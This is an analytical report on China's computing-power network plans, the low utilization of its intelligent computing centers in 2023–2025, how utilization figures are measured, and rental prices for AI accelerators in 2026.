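Bloomberg's sources said the talks were at an early stage and details could change. The total was not quite new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that in January 2025, when officials published guidelines for national data infrastructure, they projected about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. Bloomberg mainly added details about who would run the network, where the money would come from and which chips it would use.

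Nine days after the Bloomberg report, the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies mostly on public money. The next official figure, which an NDRC spokesperson gave at the end of July, was larger: 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

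The two totals could both be right if the larger one includes private companies and the smaller one doesn't, but neither seems to be an approved budget. *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) attributes the 4 trillion yuan to estimates by unnamed institutions. It also reports that the NDRC was working on a separate plan for each of six kinds of infrastructure, including computing. The plan for communications networks came out in November, but the government doesn't seem to have published the computing plan by early December 2026, so the 2028 goal and the 80 percent share still rest on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

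### Would it pool small sites or build large ones?

Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told Bloomberg that a unified network would pool scattered regional resources and give businesses better access to them. It would probably do both, but the pooling would mostly mean sending whole jobs to idle machines. Bloomberg also reported that the government wants to spread AI in healthcare, transport and city management. Most of that work is inference or fine-tuning, which a single center can handle.

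The new money would also pay for larger sites. Guo Mingjun of the NDRC's State Information Center named very large AI clusters and scheduling as two priorities for the 4 trillion yuan, according to People's Daily. Industry insiders expect small sites to spread through eastern cities, medium ones to go up near the hubs and the largest to be near wind and solar power, according to 华龙网's *4万亿算力网开建 国产算力生态加速成型* (2026). The NDRC has warned that regions should not all rush to build at once, according to the same report.

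Cost also favors building a new cluster. China Mobile's order for 20,480 supernode chips was worth about 11.6 billion yuan, including network and storage equipment. At that price, the 58,000 Ascend 950PRs needed to finish 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost about 33 billion yuan before buildings and power, or less than 2 percent of the 2 trillion. A government that wanted a cluster of this size could buy one much more easily than it could assemble the same capacity from dozens of old centers with different owners and chips.

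Some sites now under construction are large enough to make long-distance links less necessary. According to Xinhua, the first phase of a center in Qingyang, in the Gansu hub, is planned to supply up to 108 EFLOPS. That is more than three times what the 100-day run needs. It isn't clear who will own the accelerators or whether they will form one cluster.

Joining neighboring buildings is far easier than joining centers in Shanghai and Karamay. In Horinger, in the Inner Mongolia hub, more than 30 data-center buildings are going up within about three kilometers of one another, according to CCTV. Over that distance, fiber adds only about 15 microseconds of delay, and the owners can lay as many cables as they need. However, AI companies are behind this construction, and much of it may be private.

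## How many of the centers built in 2023 and 2024 stood idle, and why?

Nobody has published a count of the idle centers. The best figures measure computing time and suggest that customers used only about a third of what China's intelligent computing centers offered in 2024 and 2025. Some local centers had far lower usage, while a few reported more than 80 percent. The shortage of customers arose mainly because cities built centers before looking for customers, and it began before DeepSeek released its cheap and powerful R1 model in January 2025.

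### Three ways to measure use

Reports on idle centers often give a "utilization rate" without defining it. The rack-up rate is the share of a center's rack space that holds equipment. The allocation rate is the share of installed accelerators that customers have rented or the operator has assigned to a user. Effective utilization is the share of installed capacity that is steadily doing productive work.

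Suppose a center has room for 1,000 accelerators and installs 900, so its rack-up rate is 90 percent. Customers rent 540 of the 900, so its allocation rate is 60 percent. But they run jobs only half the time, so on average 270 accelerators are working and the effective utilization is 30 percent. The owner could honestly report any of these figures. If the working accelerators ran at an MFU of 40 percent, the center would deliver only 12 percent of its installed peak rate.

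心智观察所's commentary *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) distinguishes five measures, including whether the machines are switched on and whether their use brings in money. Income is worth tracking separately because some centers give computing away. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a new data center in Zhengzhou reportedly gave free vouchers to local technology companies. Vouchers can raise a center's allocation rate while it still loses money.

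The commentary also cites a case from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. A center in a western city, designed for about 1,000 accelerators, had filled less than half its racks, and customers used less than 30 percent of the installed servers. Less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was therefore in use, although the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

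The best-known claim is that 80 percent of the new capacity stood unused. It reached foreign readers in March 2025 through MIT Technology Review. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* reported that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused, citing two Chinese technology outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. That figure is an upper limit and covers only new capacity. New centers would look emptier than average in any year because they need time to install machines and find customers.

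The figure became less precise as others repeated it. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* kept the words "up to" in its summary but dropped them from the line under its headline. In 2026 a JPMorgan report mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle, which would include old ones and those without accelerators. JPMorgan may have had a different source, but this looks like the same number applied to a much broader group. 心智观察所 criticized it for mixing ordinary data centers with AI ones.

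MIT Technology Review also reported that investors had announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024, according to the market research firm KZ Consulting, and that at least 150 were finished and running by the end of 2024, according to a state-affiliated industry association. Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, reported that China Telecom's research institute had counted more than 250 intelligent computing centers built or under construction as of June 2024. The three numbers are compatible if many of the 500 projects were still planned or under construction.

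The 80 percent figure refers to computing resources, so it doesn't mean that 120 of the 150 finished centers stood idle. A few large empty centers could account for much of the unused capacity, or most centers could have been partly in use.

### The Reuters figures

In July 2025 Reuters put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent (Malay Mail, 2025). The estimate came from four unnamed sources, and Reuters didn't define utilization or limit the estimate to AI centers. Reuters also mentioned at least 7,000 computing centers licensed by MIIT. These must be mostly ordinary data centers, since even the highest counts of intelligent computing centers are in the hundreds.

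Reuters's evidence on cancellations is firmer because its reporters examined government procurement documents. They found 11 canceled data-center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months. The same documents show state investment of a little over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025. Most of the 2025 investment was in Xinjiang.

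Cancellations therefore rose about ninefold while investment rose about fifteenfold. The comparison is rough because projects vary in size, but cancellations could have risen simply because there were more projects. The increase doesn't prove that local governments had lost confidence, although Reuters interpreted it as growing concern about returns. Canceled projects also don't become idle centers, so the cancellations may have prevented some waste.

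### What the card-hours show

A card-hour is one accelerator available or in use for one hour. In the first half of 2024, customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion card-hours that intelligent computing centers supplied, according to TMTPost figures cited in ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*, a digest of two Chinese articles. TMTPost gave the rate as 32 percent. In 2025, customers used 1.4 billion of about 3.8 billion card-hours, or 36.8 percent, according to CAICT figures cited in Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026).

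These are the most useful national figures because they cover only AI centers and measure use over time. But they cannot cover all of China's accelerators. The supply of 3.8 billion card-hours equals about 434,000 accelerators available for a full year, less than a sixth of the number shipped to China in 2024 alone. The figures probably come from centers that rent computing to others. That would exclude most of the machines that big technology companies use themselves and make the figures more relevant to state-backed centers. Neither article explains the sample or whether a rented but inactive card counts as used.

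| Figure | Source | What it measures | AI centers only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese outlets, through MIT Technology Review | newly built computing resources | unclear |
| 20–30% used | four unnamed sources, Reuters | not defined | no |
| 32% used, first half of 2024 | TMTPost, through ChinaTalk | card-hours | yes |
| 36.8% used, 2025 | CAICT, through Huxiu | card-hours | yes |
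| About 30% used | server maker Inspur, through Huxiu | average use of computing power | yes |
| Under 60%, 2024 | TMTPost, through ChinaTalk | racks | no |
| Under 5%, 2024 | State Information Center, through Pan | processor use in privately held servers | no |

The figure in the last row is for the CPUs of ordinary servers, although it sometimes appears in discussions of idle AI centers. Sixth Tone misdescribes the government's 60 percent target, which is a rack-up rate, as a goal of getting 60 percent of data centers online.

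Operators keep some machines free for busy hours, so a utilization rate of one third doesn't mean that the other two thirds of the capacity was all wasted. TMTPost gives 40 to 60 percent as a reasonable rate for a public cloud and 25 to 40 percent for a government cloud. By that standard, the average was low for a public cloud and normal for a government one. However, these ranges appear alongside a proposal from Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud to run more computing through cloud services, which both companies sell. Accelerators are also expensive and quickly become outdated, so their owners need to keep them busier than ordinary servers.

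The unused 2.4 billion card-hours in 2025 equal about 274,000 accelerators standing idle all year. But the total includes short idle periods at separate sites, such as a night on 200 cards in one city and a week on 500 cards in another, so it doesn't show that enough cards were idle together for a frontier training run.

### Centers that report high use

Several centers have reported much higher use rates, and most of these figures come from the operators. CAICT repeats a claim by Ningbo's AI supercomputing center that its use rate has exceeded 80 percent since it opened in January 2023. The center had served more than 40 organizations and run more than 10,000 jobs. If the count runs to late 2025, that is about ten jobs a day, which could fill the center only if many were large or long. The center also does conventional supercomputing, so the 80 percent may partly reflect scientific simulations.

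The center in Lichuan, Hubei, reported a "fill rate" above 80 percent within three months of starting service. The term probably means the allocation rate, so the accelerators may have been allocated to users without being busy. CAICT included the center in its 2025 list of model centers, which naturally favors successes.

Yisuan, a computing company in Qingyang, in the Gansu hub, makes a similar claim. It has a cluster of about 10,000 cards with a peak of 2.5 EFLOPS, and says that utilization has been close to 80 percent since the cluster opened in 2024, according to Huanqiu. Its customers include Meitu, whose photo apps use the cluster to generate images, and Infinigence and Beilong, which sell computing services to others. The utilization figure may include capacity that Infinigence and Beilong have reserved but not yet sold to an end user.

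None of the three cases establishes an effective utilization of 80 percent, but they make it hard to believe that nearly all the new centers stood idle. CAICT, which has an incentive to present the sector favorably, wrote in November 2025 that load varied widely, especially at centers led by local governments or state investment companies. It also said the industry was starting to correct its habit of being "heavy on building, light on operating." CAICT's account probably describes the situation better than any single percentage.

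The government itself may not have better statistics. CAICT wrote in a September 2025 report on the computing economy that official statistical methods could not keep up with new capacity and that the government had long lacked a clear inventory of what it had.

### Small and remote centers

Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst, told Pan in October 2024 that some government-backed centers stood idle because they were far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. That demand was then for training large models, and few local centers were big enough for it.

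An Lin, who directs a research center at Alibaba Cloud, said some owners had exaggerated the size of their clusters. In what she called "fake" ten-thousand-card clusters, one owner's accelerators were spread across several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. Other owners had all their accelerators in one building but could not use them together on one model. A customer who needed 10,000 connected accelerators could therefore find none available, even though hundreds of thousands were idle. This is the main reason that reports of a glut and of a shortage could both be accurate. An Lin's employer competes with these owners, but her point about scattered accelerators is consistent with the sizes of the local centers.

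Small size alone doesn't explain idleness, however. Lichuan's center found local users in tourism, education, government and medicine, mostly for running trained models. The owner of a small center has a problem if it expected to rent the machines to a developer of large models, and a bigger problem if few organizations in the city want AI.

Low occupancy in the west also predates the AI boom. China Electronics News (2022) reported in April 2022 that data centers there had rack-up rates below 50 percent, and that some had been built six or seven years earlier. An official at the State Information Center told China Securities Journal (2022) that filling those racks was one of the aims of Eastern Data, Western Computing. The program then helped bring about a new wave of building in the same regions.

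Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that building in remote provinces had never made economic sense because worse performance and access offset the cheap electricity. A project manager added that many western facilities still had a network delay above 20 milliseconds in mid-2025. Neither objection applies well to training. In 2022, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, listed training among the tasks that suit the west and inference among those that suit the east.

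Two companies in the western hubs illustrate this. Yisuan's cluster attracted Meitu even though it is in a part of Gansu far from any large technology company. Xu and Jiao report in *从存到算,百人团队“算”出近2亿营收* that Xiyun Suanli, a data center company in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia hub, had nearly half its cabinets empty at the end of 2020. It cleared out its remaining storage customers to make room for accelerators, and its revenue fell from 30 million yuan to less than 10 million in 2022, but later rose to nearly 200 million. The company's location didn't change, so what it offered must have mattered more.

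Remoteness became a bigger handicap when demand began to move from training to inference. A center near Shanghai that lost its training customers could offer to run a chatbot for a local bank, but a center in western China was less able to compete for such work, at least for services that have to answer quickly.

### Chips and operators

Idle capacity was worst at clusters owned by state telecom companies and local governments, according to the business magazine Caijing (summarized by ChinaTalk). Caijing blamed this partly on Chinese chips, which were usable but still awkward to work with. An expert quoted by TMTPost said Huawei and the telecom companies had built large clusters before customers were ready to use them.

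Chinese chips can't be the whole explanation either. The Hangzhou AI computing center runs entirely on domestic hardware and software and had served more than 500 local schools and companies by late 2025, according to CAICT. Nvidia cards also sat idle. TMTPost's sources described buyers from outside the industry who hoarded them hoping for a quick profit and put them in whatever data center they could find, without solving basic stability problems. Customers leave if their jobs keep crashing, so a badly run center with good chips may be less useful than a well-run one with mediocre chips.

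Reports of poor management had appeared by September 2024, when Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cited Chinese investigations that found data-center companies lacked the skills for complex AI work and had overestimated demand. Some cities seem to have reached the same conclusion. Dezhou, in Shandong, for example, issued a tender worth about 200 million yuan that made one contractor responsible for design, construction, equipment and operation. The contractor had to run the center for at least five years and earn a minimum income from computing each year.

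A clause like Dezhou's changes who bears the loss. Under the older arrangement, a supplier could install the equipment, get paid and leave the city to find customers. Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center warned in April 2024 that many places were building centers to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than the market.

### Why cities built without customers

Local officials had reasons to build a center even if few people would use it. According to Huxiu, their superiors assess them by the size of the investment, the number of racks and the PFLOPS, while an operator's income depends on the card-hours it sells. Officials can report all three of their figures as soon as a center opens. An employee of a chip startup told Pan that provincial governments gave little thought to how a center would operate.

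A center could also help a city raise money. 心智观察所 explains that a state investment company can put the center on its balance sheet, use it to obtain policy funds and bank credit, and show it to businesses it wants to attract. MIT Technology Review described private developers who similarly used AI projects to get cheap electricity, state-backed loans and land. Such investors could benefit even if the accelerators never earned much, which is probably why low prices and warnings from Beijing didn't stop them sooner.

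Plans for centers spread to some unlikely places. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan, more than 60 times the total sales that Wuxi, a much richer city, had made through its platform by late 2025. Jixi, a coal-mining city near the Russian border, signed a deal worth 14 billion yuan in May 2024, more than half of the state investment that Reuters found for that year. Both were plans, which may shrink a great deal before anyone orders equipment.

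However, local governments weren't the biggest investors. Caijing found at least 27.5 billion yuan of local projects between January and mid-October 2024, compared with 84.5 billion in computing investment planned for the year by China Mobile and China Telecom. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course to spend more than 130 billion. Even if every new local center had stood idle, most of China's new accelerators would probably have been elsewhere, although the local figure is incomplete.

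The western center with about 1,000 accelerators gives an idea of the losses. At less than 15 percent use, it sold at most 1.3 million card-hours a year, so its running costs alone were at least about 23 yuan per card-hour. According to MIT Technology Review, a server with eight H100s rented for around 75,000 yuan a month in early 2025, or about 13 yuan per card-hour. The center's chips were slower, so it could not have charged even that much.

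For poorer cities, the wider economic benefits may not make up for such losses. CAICT studied 336 cities from 2017 to 2022 and found that a 1 percent increase in computing capacity went with a 0.04 percent increase in GDP. It concluded that in cities with low GDP, the benefit didn't yet cover the money spent. The data end before most intelligent computing centers opened, but a center with few users is unlikely to do better.

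### Did DeepSeek empty the centers?

A popular explanation is that DeepSeek made the centers unnecessary. Its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was open, so companies could adapt it instead of training their own large models. Sixth Tone gives this explanation and reports that only about 10 percent of 144 companies registered to develop large language models were still investing in large-scale training.

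R1 was released in January 2025, too late to explain the earlier reports of idle centers. TMTPost's rate of 32 percent is for the first half of 2024, Shan's warning is from April 2024, and Fang spoke of idle centers that October. By November 2024, TMTPost had also reported a very similar decline in training. Of 188 government-approved models, only about 10 percent were still in training, nearly half of the developers had turned to applications, and more than 30 percent of the models had made no further progress. ChinaTalk warns that these numbers had no stated source.

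Demand for pretraining fell in 2024 mainly because too many companies had started in 2023. Dozens of them had tried to build general-purpose models in what the Chinese press called the battle of a hundred models, and they bought chips in a panic as American export controls tightened, sometimes at up to twice Nvidia's official price. Most then found they could not compete. The big technology companies also temporarily slowed their own training after their models came close to GPT-4. By the time many centers opened, their intended customers were gone. Earlier open models, including DeepSeek's own, may also have reduced demand, since a company could fine-tune one instead of training from scratch.

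R1 probably sped up the loss of training customers, but it also brought new customers for inference. Lichuan, for example, installed all versions of DeepSeek in February 2025 and reported its high fill rate soon afterward. Total use also rose. Customers used 560 million card-hours in half of 2024, or about 1.1 billion at an annual rate, and 1.4 billion in 2025. If TMTPost and CAICT counted in the same way, use grew by 25 percent and supply by only about 12 percent. R1 therefore did not cause a collapse in overall use, though a center built purely for training could still have lost business.

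Technical experts at several companies told Caijing in late 2024 that the gap between falling training demand and rising inference demand might last until mid-2025. The 2025 average of 36.8 percent suggests they were somewhat optimistic, at least about the centers in CAICT's sample.

### The plan to resell spare capacity

Beijing responded by restricting new projects and trying to sell existing computing capacity. By late 2024 the NDRC had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for centers in the eight hubs if they used Huawei chips, according to TMTPost. In 2025 Beijing began a nationwide assessment, examined projects planned after 20 March more strictly, and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that new projects would need a purchase agreement for their computing and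 a minimum utilization ratio. Reuters could not learn the exact thresholds. A purchase agreement would address the main cause of idle capacity, unless the buyer were another arm of the same city government.

The resale plan came from MIIT, which was working with the three state telecom companies on a national cloud service for surplus computing. Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, described it at a conference in June 2025. Customers would state how much computing and network capacity they needed, and the service would find it for them. They would not need to know which chips it ran on. His slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing nationwide through common standards.

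Reselling can raise the allocation rate of a center that works well but lacks local customers, but it cannot fill empty racks and doesn't help much if customers have already rejected the chips or the operator. Some analysts doubted that one service could work across so many makes of chip.

In Shenzhen, a company called Zhicheng Yiyun runs a city platform that schedules work across five makes of chip, including Ascend. The company reports resource utilization of 78 percent, according to CAICT, but doesn't define the rate. Shenzhen also has far more AI businesses than most cities, so joining a platform wouldn't necessarily bring a center in Gansu the same result.

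A few places have avoided the problem by not building their own centers. In 2024, Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, set up a public computing service that uses accelerators in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Guangdong and elsewhere in Zhejiang, which together provide more than 100 PFLOPS. CAICT reports that local companies pay 25 percent less for computing on average, and that the county avoided the risk of building a large data center.

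## Has the demand of 2026 filled the idle capacity?

Demand in 2026 has filled only part of the idle capacity. Customers competed for Nvidia's better chips and for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the rent for an H100 server near Beijing rose by almost half between June and November. But servers with the older Ascend 910B, which many state-backed centers probably have, were hard to rent out even at low prices. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 utilization figure for state-backed centers, so most of the evidence comes from rents.

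### Agents and tokens

Much of the new demand came from AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug. The model repeatedly rereads files and its own earlier steps, so one task can use far more tokens than a chat answer. By late 2026 China was using about 175 trillion tokens a day, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier, according to *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a summary of brokers' research by the financial news site CFi.CN.

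Token counts exaggerate the growth in demand for accelerators, because newer models and software need less computing per token. The brokers put growth in Chinese demand for computing at 417 percent and in supply at 128 percent. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud also said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), but he may have been referring to the same estimate. Brokers recommend shares in rental companies and Tencent sells computing, so both had reasons to stress a shortage.

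If those growth rates covered one year and applied to the centers in CAICT's card-hour figures, use would have risen from 36.8 percent of supply in 2025 to about 83 percent in 2026, or to about 69 percent with MIIT's faster supply growth of 177 percent. Demand was probably spread much less evenly across centers than this estimate implies. Internet companies were the main renters, according to a July CFi.CN summary, and a few hundred old chips in a small city are of little use to them.

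CAICT's vice president, Ao Li, cited another measure in November. Developers used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in one week on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). This is weaker evidence about China's centers, because the developers can be anywhere and foreign companies can run open Chinese models on their own machines.

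### What a server costs to rent

The best-documented Chinese rental prices come from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company. On 21 September, SMM (2026) launched a composite index that converts the rents of several chips, including the H100, A100, H20, Ascend 910B and RTX 4090, into an hourly price for an H100. The index covers whole servers that customers can get within two weeks and rent for a month or more.

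On 20 November the index stood at 16.535 yuan per card-hour. For a server with eight H100s, that is about 95,000 yuan a month, close to the 96,000 yuan that CFi.CN gives for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region in November. The two figures support each other, unless the brokers took theirs from SMM.

The table shows quoted rents in 2026. The hourly figures assume eight cards per server and a 30-day month. The H100 rents near Beijing come from CFi.CN and the others from SMM.

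| Chip | Month | Rent per server, yuan a month | Yuan per card-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | August | 140,000 | 24.3 |
| Nvidia H100, near Beijing | June | 65,000 | 11.3 |
| Nvidia H100, near Beijing | November | 96,000 | 16.7 |
| Nvidia H100, Zhejiang | August | 76,000 | 13.2 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | August | 11,500–16,000 | 2.0–2.8 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | July | about 7,000 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B2 | July | 13,500–15,000 | 2.3–2.6 |

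Some of these are single price quotes, but they fit a general shortage of Nvidia chips. Before August, the H200 rented for 120,000 to 135,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). Even gaming cards were scarce. SMM's *4090 Market Differentiation Evident* (2026) reports that large clusters of the RTX 4090, a card from 2022, were out of stock.

The June rent for an H100 server was below the roughly 75,000 yuan that MIT Technology Review reported for early 2025, during the glut. So part of the later increase made up for an earlier fall, although the November rent was 28 percent above the early 2025 level.

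Huawei's 910B2, a version of the 910B, is the clearest exception. Per PFLOPS of peak performance, it rented for roughly 4,200 yuan a month in July, about half the 8,200 yuan for an H100 in June. Yet its sales were struggling, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026), while the newer 910C was in short supply, so customers were not rejecting Huawei's chips in general. Other Chinese chipmakers were growing quickly too, with Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue almost 19 times that of a year earlier, according to 张's *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (2026).

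SMM's index doesn't capture every price in the state-backed centers. It leaves out customized capacity and deals outside the public market, and local companies with city vouchers may pay well below the listed rate. An average across several chips can also rise while there is little demand for one of them.

### Did rents soften in November?

In late November, the American news site The Information reported that the global GPU rental market had softened. In the week to 28 November, however, rents for Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 rose, while the B300's fell by 5.7 percent to $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

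Contract prices may be an early sign of a weaker market. The B200's spot rent was 28 percent higher in November than in May, but the price of two-year contracts had risen only 14 percent, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Customers may have expected part of the increase to be temporary. However, Nvidia said on 17 November that some multi-year leases on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, had renewed at up to double the old price, as 张 reports.

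The softening doesn't seem to have reached China by then. In November, H100 rents near Beijing were still far above their June level, and CFi.CN described a continuing shortage on 5 December. But a monthly figure could miss a drop in the last week. China's market is also partly separate, because export controls keep surplus American chips from moving there freely.

Cheaper foreign computing could still draw customers away from Chinese centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds.

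### Overbuilt or badly measured?

*Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), a May commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that China overbuilt. It says the Eastern Data, Western Computing program led provinces to compete for data centers with subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rents. Many western sites lacked good fiber connections, skilled staff and nearby customers, and some had utilization of only 20 to 30 percent.

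The commentary explains well how centers became idle, but it is weak evidence about 2026. Its sources on idle capacity include the MIT Technology Review and Reuters articles from 2025, and its 20 to 30 percent figure matches Reuters's old estimate. The commentary also treats electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent for centers with domestic chips as a sign of weak demand. But those chips use more power for the same work, as the commentary points out, so Beijing could have wanted the subsidies even if every center were full.

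In a survey SemiAnalysis published in September, Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building. They put China's data-center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Another 20 gigawatts or so in China had planned opening dates. They call the idea that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity, nearly all of it rented.

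However, they also say in their survey that vacancy is high, that owners compete heavily on price, and that there is overbuilding alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Their disagreement with The Strategist is therefore smaller than it looks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) even writes that China has underinvested in data centers relative to the United States, which can be true even if some of China's data centers are empty.

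### Why the two accounts measure different things

SemiAnalysis measures critical IT power, the electricity available for computing equipment at each site, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. This includes power for ordinary servers, and a tenant can lease a hall months before its accelerators arrive. SemiAnalysis plans to add AI capacity to the Chinese survey.

Most of the 24 gigawatts can't be powering accelerators. A CloudMatrix 384 uses about 560 kilowatts for 300 PFLOPS. At that efficiency, all 2,185 EFLOPS of China's intelligent computing in June 2026 would need about 4 gigawatts. Older chips use more power for the same peak performance, so the real figure may be somewhat higher.

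The state telecom companies own about a third of the capacity, or 8 gigawatts. If they filled it with CloudMatrix machines, they would have about 4,300 EFLOPS, almost twice the national total. Much of their space must therefore hold ordinary servers or be empty.

The local centers are too small to affect SemiAnalysis's figure much, even if all of them were idle. A center with 1,000 older accelerators needs roughly a megawatt. At a megawatt each, the 150 or so centers running by the end of 2024 would use 0.15 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of China's data center fleet.

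MIIT's rack-up rate is the nearest thing to an official figure on use in 2026. It was 71.4 percent for all computing facilities in June, up from less than 60 percent in 2024 if the two figures are comparable. This suggests data centers in general filled up. But the rate includes private sites and ordinary servers, so it shows little about how busy the state-backed accelerators were.

### The wrong chip, hour or place

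*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DigiTimes, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Agents and language models created a shortage of advanced capacity, while some lower- and mid-tier capacity stayed underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination and scheduling. The rents fit this explanation well, since the 910C was scarce and there was little demand for the 910B2.

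Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global. He blamed mismatches in chip type, location and timing. Capacity is short at busy hours and idle at others, and because prices don't vary by time of day, customers have no reason to wait until night.

Location as well as chip type affected whether 910B2 servers could be rented out. SMM describes possible renters who already had equipment in their own data centers and wanted to combine it with the rented servers in one cluster. The deals stalled because the servers were in other intelligent computing centers and the owner could not easily move them. A lower price would not have solved this. The main interest came from companies that wanted servers to fill empty data-center space.

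This was in the Yangtze River Delta, one of China's richest regions, so remoteness wasn't the main problem. And the highest quote for an RTX 5090 server in early August was 16,000 yuan, in the west, compared with 11,500 for one in southern China. Two quotes aren't enough to establish a regional pattern, but a western center with popular chips evidently didn't have to offer low prices.

Cheap western power also matters less than the program's planners suggested. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article by Irene and Nick, cites an estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a large AI data center. Most of the money goes into chips and construction. Halving the electricity bill would therefore save about 2.5 percent of the total cost, which is less than a center would lose by leaving its chips idle for one extra month in ten.

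Some western hubs may have little to offer AI companies, so more demand for tokens would do little to fill them. According to Irene and Nick, a March 2026 report in Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, found that some of these hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing.

### What a well-run private fleet achieves

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) analyzes six months of 2025 records from a shared Alibaba cluster with 155,410 accelerators, about 60 percent of them from makers other than Nvidia. The records show how much use a large company can get from a varied fleet, but they exclude the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which runs on separate clusters.

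High-priority jobs, such as live services and training, took up 68 percent of the accelerators. Alibaba raised the allocation rate to 93 percent by offering the rest at a discount for jobs it could interrupt, such as running a model over a large batch of documents overnight. The system stopped these jobs when a high-priority user needed the chips.

The discount helped most with an unpopular non-Nvidia chip that Li and colleagues call XPU-A. High-priority jobs took up only 43 percent of these chips, but the cheaper jobs raised the total to 90 percent. Alibaba's engineers also tuned the software for the chip, and high-priority demand for it grew to 2.5 times its earlier level.

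A local center could copy this, but it would need enough customers with work that can wait. Alibaba had 81 departments submitting jobs, and software engineers to improve the chips those departments avoided. A city with 1,000 older Ascend chips and a few hospitals as customers has too few customers and no such engineers.

Even at Alibaba, the computing units of GPUs running live inference were active for a median of only 6 percent of the time. The companies keep chips in reserve for busy hours and breakdowns, and a language model can fill a chip's memory while using little of its calculation speed. A rented chip may therefore be doing what its customer paid for even when its computing units are mostly inactive.

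This makes CAICT's 36.8 percent for 2025 harder to judge. If CAICT counted every rented card-hour as used, the centers were far behind Alibaba's 93 percent, but if it counted only the hours when the chips were calculating, they may not have been doing badly.

Alibaba also had trouble finding idle chips in one place. In one test, it had enough free A100s for eight jobs of 128 chips each, but could not have fit even one of those jobs under a single network switch. Staying under one switch made a common type of data exchange 27 percent faster. Operators of scattered city centers face the same problem on a larger scale.

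### What became of the older centers?

Public information about individual local centers mostly stops in 2025. Lichuan, Ningbo and the company Yisuan in Qingyang reported high use that year, but none seems to have a public figure for 2026. No report seems to name a center that was idle in 2024 and has since reopened, changed owners or bought new chips. The western center whose racks were less than half full is still unnamed, and the 2026 articles that cite it repeat the older figures.

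In July, operators and large platforms were taking over scattered Nvidia GPUs from small and medium data centers and subletting them, according to SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026). This took less money up front than buying new chips. SMM names no sellers, and many may be private, but a city with a few hundred A800s would have been a likely supplier.

Demand for old Nvidia chips was strong enough that customers began to reserve them. The first deals that fixed a future rental price for A100 servers appeared in August, according to Eastmoney's *A100系列首现租赁期货 算力租赁交易形态再进化* (2026). The A100 came out in 2020, so old chips alone don't make a center useless.

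Centers with 910Bs had a harder time. SMM expected operators to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in the fourth quarter, which would ease the shortage of advanced computing but give customers even less reason to choose a 910B. Still, SMM thinks growing demand for inference with Chinese models could eventually raise the 910B2's price.

Some of these centers might lose money even at full occupancy. If the anonymous center in western China filled all 1,000 of its planned accelerator slots with 910B2s and rented out every server at 13,500 yuan a month, it would bring in about 20 million yuan a year, but its running costs would be more than 30 million. With H100s rented at the November rate near Beijing, it would bring in about 144 million.

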